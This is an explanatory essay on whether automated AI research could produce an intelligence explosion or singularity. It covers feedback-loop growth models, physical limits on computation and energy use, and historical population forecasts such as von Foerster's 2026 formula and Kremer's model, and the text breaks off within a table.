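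Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says the usual way to find out is to compare growth rates, as in the chip example. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns appear strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using the number of human researchers to represent research effort. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so the loop would accelerate once AI did the research. In their model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without additional hardware.

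This finding is the most direct answer to the argument from diminishing returns, but it has two weaknesses. Computing hardware was also growing over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the larger experiments that the hardware made possible. The comparison also covers only levels of technology that AI has already passed. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, though less strongly, because a trend over several years is better evidence than a single case.

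### Tasks that AI cannot do

The substitution L = CA assumes that AI can do all the research. If it cannot, Thorstad argues, the steps that remain slow limit the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. His examples of steps that might be hard to speed up are mining materials, building factories and generating electricity.

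The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When some essential tasks improve quickly and others do not, the slow ones take up a growing share of total costs and eventually limit how fast the economy grows, which economists call the Baumol effect. Aghion and his co-authors therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

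Tadepalli builds their task-based approach into a model of AI research that separates two ways AI can improve. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, with people doing the rest. "Efficiency" is how much work AI does on its tasks with a given amount of hardware. Efficiency includes quality, so an AI that writes better code on the same hardware counts as more efficient.

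How much the human tasks hold back research depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The model represents this by σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and all the human researchers move to the other 10%. If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so total research can rise at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, the limit is about 370-fold, which leaves room for an enormous acceleration.

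The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware with a fixed number of people, the model requires two conditions:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first concerns efficiency. A 1% rise in the general level of AI technology raises efficiency by η%, and if η is 1, the condition reduces to λ > β, as in the simpler model. The second concerns capability. The same 1% rise in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%, and this share has to shrink fast enough that the remaining human work does not become the limit. (The two expressions are ratios, so their values are not comparable with r, although the threshold is 1 in each case.)

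Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does much more of the tasks it can already do, but research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more tasks. Suppose there are 100 human researchers and enough hardware for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks AI learns to do, total research cannot exceed the work of 1,100 people until the software becomes more efficient.

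This result is in one respect more favourable to an explosion than the emphasis on full automation suggests. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate as long as that share keeps shrinking quickly enough. This conclusion assumes that μ and η stay constant at every level of technology. If the last tasks were much harder to automate than the earlier ones, the second condition would eventually fail. When Tadepalli put recent data into the model, both conditions held in 49% of simulated cases, but he warns that this figure is not a probability.

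The model leaves out what may be one of the largest bottlenecks, the hardware AI researchers need for experiments, such as training an AI system to see whether a new method works. This is in addition to the hardware they run on. If experiments are essential and the hardware for them is fixed, adding AI researchers may only make the wait for it longer. According to Tadepalli, published estimates of how well research labour can substitute for computing power range from not at all to fairly easily. The model also excludes an explosion driven by AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, since it treats such judgement only as higher efficiency on an existing task.

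### Several loops at once

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI might improve software, improve chip technology or expand chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These percentages are the authors' judgements, and the paper rates acceleration as more likely when all three loops work together.

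In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a general model of the economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for further research everywhere. These two effects reinforce each other and can offset diminishing returns, so whether growth becomes explosive depends on their combination. An economist who examined each sector separately could therefore fail to predict explosive growth.

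As a simplified case, suppose that the ratio of λ to β is 0.6 for both software and chips. Neither loop could accelerate alone, because each ratio is below 1. Now suppose the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, and that this labour improves both. A gain in either one then speeds up research on the other. The two ratios add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

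But the additional loops are slower. Ord estimates that better software for organising an AI system's work can take seconds to design and a better training process can take months, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology can take decades to develop. Including chips makes acceleration more likely but may delay much of it. The equations so far cannot represent this delay because they all assume that each gain speeds up research immediately.

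### Why infinity requires ever shorter rounds

Feedback takes time to travel around a loop. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the noise well. In AI, a company has to design, train and test a system before the system can help build its successor, and one round may take months or years.

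This delay removes the singularity from equations that otherwise have one. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, with time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that the improvement arrives once a year, in a single step of size A². A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. It reaches about ten trillion after six years and keeps growing double-exponentially, but it is finite at every date. The same is true for any growth function, because only finitely many rounds can take place before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

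Reaching infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to become shorter and shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and writes it as T_n for the nth round. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a limited time.
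- The gains in A add up without limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 of a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the first million take about 14.4 years, but the total grows without limit. If they last 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, infinitely many take less than 20 months.

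Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of the gains matters to whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years, but it remains finite at every later date. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years. With one year left, A has risen by only about 461, and each round is already far too short for anything physical to happen.

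Runaway growth therefore needs large gains or short rounds, and it can happen even if every round is the same length. But growth becomes infinite only if the rounds shrink to nothing. In the continuous equations, only a narrow range of functions gave growth that was super-exponential but never infinite. Ord concludes that such growth becomes the normal outcome for a strong feedback loop once the model includes the length of the rounds.

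A falling doubling time is evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that a singularity is approaching. In the example where A² arrives once a year, A grows more than three million-fold in the sixth year, doubling every 17 days on average. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, even though every round still takes a full year.

### Solomonoff's example and the shortest possible round

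Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop with shrinking rounds in 1985. Ord retells a simple version. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the research. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

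2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, the speed of computers is infinite. According to Ord, Moravec later showed that the improvement does not have to be exponential. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

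Solomonoff's example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. The figures for semiconductors suggest that each one needs about 14% more than the last. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years. Duplicated effort has a larger effect, raising the total to about 8.2 years if λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same. In this example, diminishing returns and duplicated effort delay the singularity but do not prevent it.

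A minimum length for each round prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. In Solomonoff's original series, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it and every later doubling take a month, so growth is exponential from then on.

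Doubling every month is still extremely fast, a 4,096-fold increase every year. With a minimum of six months, the first three doublings take 42 months, after which speed increases only fourfold each year. Any minimum rules out infinite speed, but whether the growth counts as an explosion depends on how long the minimum is.

Up to 46.5 months, the versions with and without the one-month minimum are identical. Someone who measured only computer speed would see the same accelerating curve in both, and might predict infinite speed at 48 months. To tell the two apart in advance, they would have to know how short a round can become.

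Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement are already very short, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software that organises its work, but they involve only a small part of what makes AI better. An agent that repeatedly rewrote this software without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps reducing the time needed to train its successor. Ord expects this time to reach some lower limit too, though nobody has shown what that limit is.

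### Ord's phases of an explosion

If rounds have a minimum length and each improves AI by about the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases, which he numbers from 0. The last column of the table applies these phases to Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum and adds a ceiling at about a million times the level at which AI takes over.

| Phase | What happens | Growth | Example |
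|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | exponential at a human pace | one doubling every two years |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and the rounds get shorter | accelerating | five doublings in 46.5 months |
| 2 | AI does all the research and the rounds are as short as possible | exponential at a machine pace | one doubling a month |
| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling | levelling off | begins after roughly another 15 months |

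Growth is super-exponential only in phase 1, and even there the acceleration fades as the rounds approach their minimum length. In the example, phase 1 accounts for only five of the 20 doublings between its start and the ceiling. Most of the doublings happen in phase 2, when growth is exponential.

The phases occur in this order only if the rounds reach their minimum length before growth reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling were only ten times the starting level, growth would level off during phase 1, and AI would never reach a steady machine pace. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in phase 2 would be linear. The ceiling could also be far below the limit set by physics, because a shortage of training data, or the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, might stop the process first.

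## What the laws of physics allow

Physics sets an upper limit on any intelligence explosion. A computer is a physical object that holds energy, gives off heat and takes up space, so physicists can calculate limits that apply to any computer, however it is built. Turning these limits on computation into limits on intelligence takes further assumptions.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, with a value of either 0 or 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release an amount of heat of at least

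E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one watt is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same final state, so the information in an erased bit cannot vanish. It passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

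Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, applies only when a computer discards information. In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation uses at least this much energy, but he was wrong. Flipping a bit loses no information, because a second flip restores it, so a flip has no minimum energy. Combining two bits with the operation AND does lose information, because a result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, so in principle computing need not use up energy. In practice every machine makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing a faulty bit, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

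### The speed and memory of a one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. Planck's reduced constant, ħ, is 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds, so the limit is about 6 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule. E is the energy the computer holds, whereas Landauer's limit concerns the energy it turns into heat. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor slows down in proportion.

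Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass is available as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10^16 joules, and the laptop can perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Its memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. The bound assumes a system of finite size and energy whose own gravity is weak, although black holes meet it exactly. For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, it comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's laptop falls far short of that. He estimated its memory by counting the states available to a kilogram of matter converted entirely into radiation, and got 2.1 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin. Squeezing the laptop into a black hole would reach Bekenstein's bound but shrink the memory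 to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, because R would be much smaller than an atomic nucleus.

Lloyd did not expect anyone to build such a machine, whose memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

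These numbers can be compared with those for a real chip. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the H100, a leading AI chip made by Nvidia. It has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and draws 700 watts. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which is typical, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter is roughly 7 × 10^20 times faster, or 69 doublings.

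Only reversible computers could cross most of that gap. If each of the 10^40 operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power that all of humanity uses. At the H100's 700 watts, Landauer's limit allows about 17,000 times as many erasures per second as the chip now performs switches. That is 14 doublings instead of 69, and reaching all 14 would require that no energy be lost in the wires or used for reliability.

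### The room left in present chips

Ho and his co-authors set out to estimate how far the present technology, called CMOS, can approach such limits. They started from Landauer's minimum and added what a working chip needs. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and an arithmetic operation involves at least dozens of transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires that carry signals between them, which now seems to take more energy than the switching itself. (Their figure for Landauer's minimum, 4 × 10^−21 joules, leaves out the factor ln 2, but this is a tiny error beside the other uncertainties.)

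The estimate comes from random combinations of values drawn from a plausible range for each of these quantities. The central result was that CMOS chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000.

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. The efficiency of graphics chips, the kind most used for AI, had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach the limit after 21 years. If the 207-fold estimate were off by a factor of five, the date would move by only about six years. If the trend continued after the paper appeared, one of the 7.7 doublings had already happened by late 2026.

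This estimate covers only digital, electronic chips that discard information as they work. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, optical connections and designs that merge memory with processing, any of which could do better. They also note that an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. However cheap the hardware becomes, the cost of electricity will limit how far the price of computing can fall unless power gets cheaper too.

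### From human power use to the output of the Sun

People can also get more computation by building more chips and supplying more power. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 2 × 10^13 times as much. Humanity's energy use would match the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings, which would take about 1,350 years at 2.3% growth a year, or 44 years if it doubled every year.

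Exponential growth would also exhaust any fixed stock of fuel much sooner than constant use would. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion, could meet humanity's energy needs for 25 billion years at today's rate of use. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the deuterium would last about 680 years, and at 15% it would last less than 150. They chose 15% because AI's electricity demand has recently grown at about that rate, and they calculate that energy use growing this fast would match the Sun's total output in about 200 years. Even if AI's demand kept growing at that rate, it would take longer to reach that level, because they apply the rate to all human energy use. AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that smaller base would add roughly 40 years. They also accept that rising electricity prices or more efficient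 hardware could slow the growth long before then.

Growth confined to Earth meets a limit much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates the average surface temperature in kelvin as

T = ((F(1 − α) + p)/4σ)^(1/4) + 33

F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share of it that Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^−8), which relates temperature to radiated power. The 33 is a simple allowance for the greenhouse effect. p is human power use per square metre of Earth's cross-section, currently about 0.16 watts. Murphy finds that if power use grew by 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

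The table starts from 20 terawatts and uses Murphy's equation for the two rows on waste heat. The row for 1°C ignores knock-on effects such as melting ice.

| Threshold | Multiple of today's power use | Doublings | Years at 2.3% a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 1°C | about 100 | 6.6 | 200 | 7 |
| Power use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 | 13 | 400 | 13 |
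| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 13,000 | 14 | 420 | 14 |
| Power use equals the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 44 | 1,350 | 44 |

Murphy uses the calculation to show that growth must stop, and he does not expect anyone to boil the oceans. Growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years, and waste heat is still only a tenth of the present heat imbalance from climate change. The equation also assumes that energy use adds heat beyond the sunlight Earth already absorbs, as nuclear power does. Solar panels largely redirect heat that would have arrived anyway, and machines in space would not warm Earth at all. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) extends the reasoning to other Earth-like planets, where any technological species whose energy use kept growing exponentially would face the same problem.

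### The speed of light and cubic growth

Leaving the solar system removes the heat problem but not the limit on growth. A civilization that spreads in all directions occupies a sphere whose edge cannot move outwards faster than light. If stars are evenly spread, the resources inside grow at most as the cube of time. Cubic growth corresponds to r = 2/3 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, so it is slower than exponential growth and does not produce a singularity.

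Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this limit takes effect. A sphere of radius X whose edge moves at the speed of light, c, grows in volume at a rate of 3c/X. Energy use can therefore grow by 2.3% a year only up to a radius of about 130 light years, and by 15% only up to 20 light years, where the civilization would be using about 130 times the Sun's output. A civilization that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit at 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. At 1,000 light years, growth could not exceed 0.3% a year.

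Extrapolating a percentage rate beyond this point gives impossible results. Murphy notes that 2.3% annual growth would take humanity from using the power of the Sun to using that of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy in another 1,100 years, although light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Ord makes the same point about AI, noting that even if a machine that used a whole galaxy could be more intelligent than one that used a single star, it would take a very long time to build.

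### Proposals for unlimited computation

Several physicists have nevertheless looked for ways to perform infinitely many operations. In 1979 Freeman Dyson proposed that life in an expanding universe could think forever on a finite store of energy. Landauer's formula shows why this might work. Suppose that in each era a civilization uses half of its remaining energy and runs its computers at a quarter of the previous temperature. The energy used halves each time, but the energy needed for each erasure falls to a quarter, so the number of erasures doubles. The total number of erasures grows without limit, and the energy never runs out. Cold machines get rid of heat very slowly, so the civilization would have to hibernate for longer and longer periods.

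Dyson's scheme is almost the opposite of a technological singularity. It reaches an infinite amount of thought only after infinite time, and the rate of thinking falls towards zero.

Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, set out in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), does contain a true mathematical singularity. Tipler assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. An uneven collapse would release energy without limit as the end approached, and a civilization that could steer the collapse would use that energy to compute faster and faster. It would complete infinitely many operations before the final moment, which would satisfy Ord's Zeno condition. Astronomers have little evidence for such a collapse, and their observations since the late 1990s have indicated that the expansion is speeding up.

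Accelerating expansion is also bad for Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much computing remains possible if the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, a constant energy of empty space. Distant galaxies then recede so fast that a signal sent from here can never reach them. To collect the most energy, a civilization would send out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Many of the beams would weaken on the way or never arrive, and the total collected would be about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

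An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature of about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, because its horizon emits faint radiation. Cooling a computer below this temperature takes energy, so Dyson's strategy of computing at ever lower temperatures eventually stops working. Dividing the available energy by Landauer's limit at the minimum temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that any civilization could process at one place in the whole future of the universe.

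Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. That matches the time needed to go from one bit to 1.35 × 10^120 bits, which takes 399 doublings at 18 months each. If the count starts from the number of switches one H100 makes in a year, the limit falls to about 470 years. At one doubling a month, all 399 doublings would take 33 years.

These limits would change if dark energy, which causes the acceleration, were not constant. They would become much tighter if it strengthened over time, and Dyson's scheme might work again if it faded away. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes two further defences. The first is Dyson's reply to Krauss and Starkman, who had criticised his argument. He said it survives if analogue computers replace digital ones, although his scheme still fails if the acceleration continues. The second is reversible computing, which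 could in principle run without using up energy. Krauss and Starkman accepted that this is theoretically possible but criticised it. The main difficulty is that a reversible computer cannot erase anything.

Finite memory makes the difficulty worse. A machine with N bits has only 2^N possible states, so once it has passed through all of them it must repeat itself. Even if it ran for ever, it would eventually stop producing anything new, so it could not grow endlessly.

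### Does a limit rule out a singularity?

People sometimes argue that physical limits rule out a singularity, and the argument works against the claim that computing power will become infinite. By any given date, a civilization can have reached only a finite region containing a finite amount of energy, and that energy supports only a finite number of operations per second. Infinite computation would require new physics. Such physics is conceivable, since nobody yet has a theory that covers the extreme densities at which both gravity and quantum effects matter, but this gap gives no positive reason to expect infinite computation.

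The argument does not refute the runaway claim, which requires only that the physical limit be far above human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human intelligence at that power. The 20 terawatts humanity uses could power a trillion brains, and the Sun's output could power nearly 2 × 10^25.

A much more cautious calculation also leaves room for rapid growth. AI used roughly 50 gigawatts of electricity in 2024. If it never uses more than a tenth of humanity's present power, and chips never pass the central estimate for CMOS efficiency, AI's computing power could still grow about 8,000-fold from hardware as efficient as the H100. That is 13 doublings, which would take just over a year at one doubling a month. More efficient software would add to this, since the limits don't determine how much useful thinking an AI system can get from each operation.

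That calculation shows how far computing could grow, but not how fast. A company that doubled its computing power every month would need factories, power stations and transmission lines to grow as fast. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) therefore includes Landauer's limit alongside much nearer constraints, such as schedules for making and installing chips. If each round of improvement took some minimum time, that would slow growth further. These constraints could keep progress slow for decades even if there were no ultimate physical limits.

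More computation may also bring only modest gains in intelligence. Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced linear gains in several fields. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could not predict some chaotic systems, and it could still lose a game that started from a hopeless position. An intelligence explosion could therefore reach most of the intelligence that is possible while leaving much of the available energy unused. It could also stop at a much lower level because of some flaw in the AI that started it.

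A limit on power use as high as the Sun's output would be undetectable in current data. If power use followed logistic growth towards it, the limit would reduce today's growth rate by about one part in 2 × 10^13, which is too little to measure. Continued fast progress therefore doesn't show that there is no limit, and a slowdown in the next few years would almost certainly have some other cause.

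### Growth without more energy or matter

Economists' standard reply to arguments from physical limits is that output measures value, which people can create without using more energy or materials. A better design, a cure for a disease or a counselling session may be worth a great deal and use very little of either. There is already some evidence of this "decoupling". Murphy reports that the energy used for each dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year, so output has grown by about 3%.

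Part of this trend comes from gains in efficiency, which are also limited. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of the energy they use into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) argues that information technology could speed up these gains, but only until they reach saturation.

Murphy then supposes that efficiency is no obstacle and that the rest of the economy can grow indefinitely. If energy and materials stop growing when they account for half of the economy, and total output continues to grow at 2.3% a year, their share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free compared with people's incomes, even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce more. Murphy considers this absurd, because one person could buy up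 the whole supply and raise the price. He expects the price of necessities to settle at a level that stops the rest of the economy from growing.

The weak part of this argument is the buyer who corners the market, since prices would rise long before anyone bought everything. The point about scarcity is stronger. It resembles the Baumol effect, with physical goods in place of the slow tasks, and it applies if people cannot easily replace physical goods with other things they value. Food has taken a falling share of incomes in rich countries for two centuries while its supply grew, so this history does not test Murphy's case.

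*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) puts the two sides into a common model and finds that the answer depends heavily on the model's settings. Within a plausible range of settings, waste heat could constrain the economy within a few hundred years or never. Faster population growth can greatly delay the limit because more people produce more innovations, and slower growth can do the same because fewer people use less energy. The paper calculates that historical gains in productivity could support combined growth of 1.2% a year in population and the economy. This is encouraging for people who want growth to last for thousands of years, but it offers little to anyone hoping for a singularity, since doubling at that rate takes 58 years.

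Knowledge is harder to assess because it has no agreed unit. If it is measured in bits, the limits on memory apply, and a finite store can hold only a finite number of different texts. It could also be measured by usefulness, in which case a short proof may be worth more than a large amount of data, and physics does not limit the value people assign to it. An index of that value could in principle keep rising while the physical world stayed the same size, but the rise would reflect what people prefer or are willing to pay and would not imply that machines were becoming more powerful.

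Some measures can reach infinity without breaking any physical law. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time grows without limit as the system approaches perfect reliability, and it could become infinite on a definite date. The same progress would only reach 100% if it were measured as the percentage of correct answers. Ord compares this to the equations Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916, which had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing there was infinite.

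## What the long record of population, output and invention shows

Physical limits are too remote to shape the next few decades, so evidence for or against runaway growth has to come from elsewhere, such as history. If technology has always helped people produce more technology, growth should have sped up over thousands of years, and a curve fitted to the past might show where growth was heading.

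### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. The three researchers supposed that people are different, because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. They fitted a formula to 24 published estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958:

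N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, which is hyperbolic growth with an r of about 2. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

The decimal part of 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the estimate could not identify a particular day. Kremer remarks in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that von Foerster and his two co-authors were electrical engineers, not economists, and presumably chose the date in jest.

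The table compares the formula with later population figures. The 1999 figure comes from Johansen and Sornette, and the rest come from Kremer. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next row's.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
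| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | about 1.3% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | | |

For three decades the formula seemed to underestimate population growth. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections did. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

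The growth rate fell below the formula's curve long before total population did. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, or at 2.1% in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. Under the formula it should have kept rising, and by the late 1970s it was too low. The total had been well above the curve, so it took another 20 years to fall below it. During that time, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was a success.

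The formula gave a population of about 62 trillion for 12 November 2026. The United Nations had estimated 8.2 billion for 2024, so the true population on that date was probably around 8.3 billion.

Birth rates explain the gap. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026), a Greek article, describes the usual sequence. Medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive, so the population surged. Families then chose to have fewer children, especially as people moved to cities and contraception spread. The world's birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Newsbomb quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster was right about the past and wrong about the future.

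### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer supplied the economic mechanism that the 1960 formula lacked. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention also costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × p

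Here p is the population and g is each person's productivity as an inventor. Kremer then borrowed from Thomas Malthus the assumption that technology limits population. Land is fixed, so extra people lower everyone's income until the population stops growing. A better plough or a new crop raises the number of people the land can support, and the population grows to fill the room. Combining the two assumptions gives

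growth rate of population = (g/(1 − α)) × p

where 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners, at most about a third. This is hyperbolic growth again, with an r of exactly 2.

Kremer first tested this on world population history, dividing the last million years into 37 periods and comparing the population at the start of each with its growth afterwards. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave longer periods more weight, because wars and plagues average out over them, the estimated effect hardly changed, but population accounted for 62% of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

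This is good evidence that population growth accelerated, but weaker evidence of why. Collins points out in *More people, more ideas* that the claim is hard to test because population and technology are each supposed to cause the other. The pattern was also far from steady. Without the weighting, the relationship is statistically unclear for most of the period between the decline of Rome and 1500, which includes the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

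Kremer's second test separates cause from effect better. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several inhabited regions. People on each side began with similar technology but could no longer copy one another's inventions. If larger populations invent faster, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when European ships restored contact around 1500. The last column of the table shows the densities Kremer's model gives when g is set to match the Old World.

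| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | none | 0 | |

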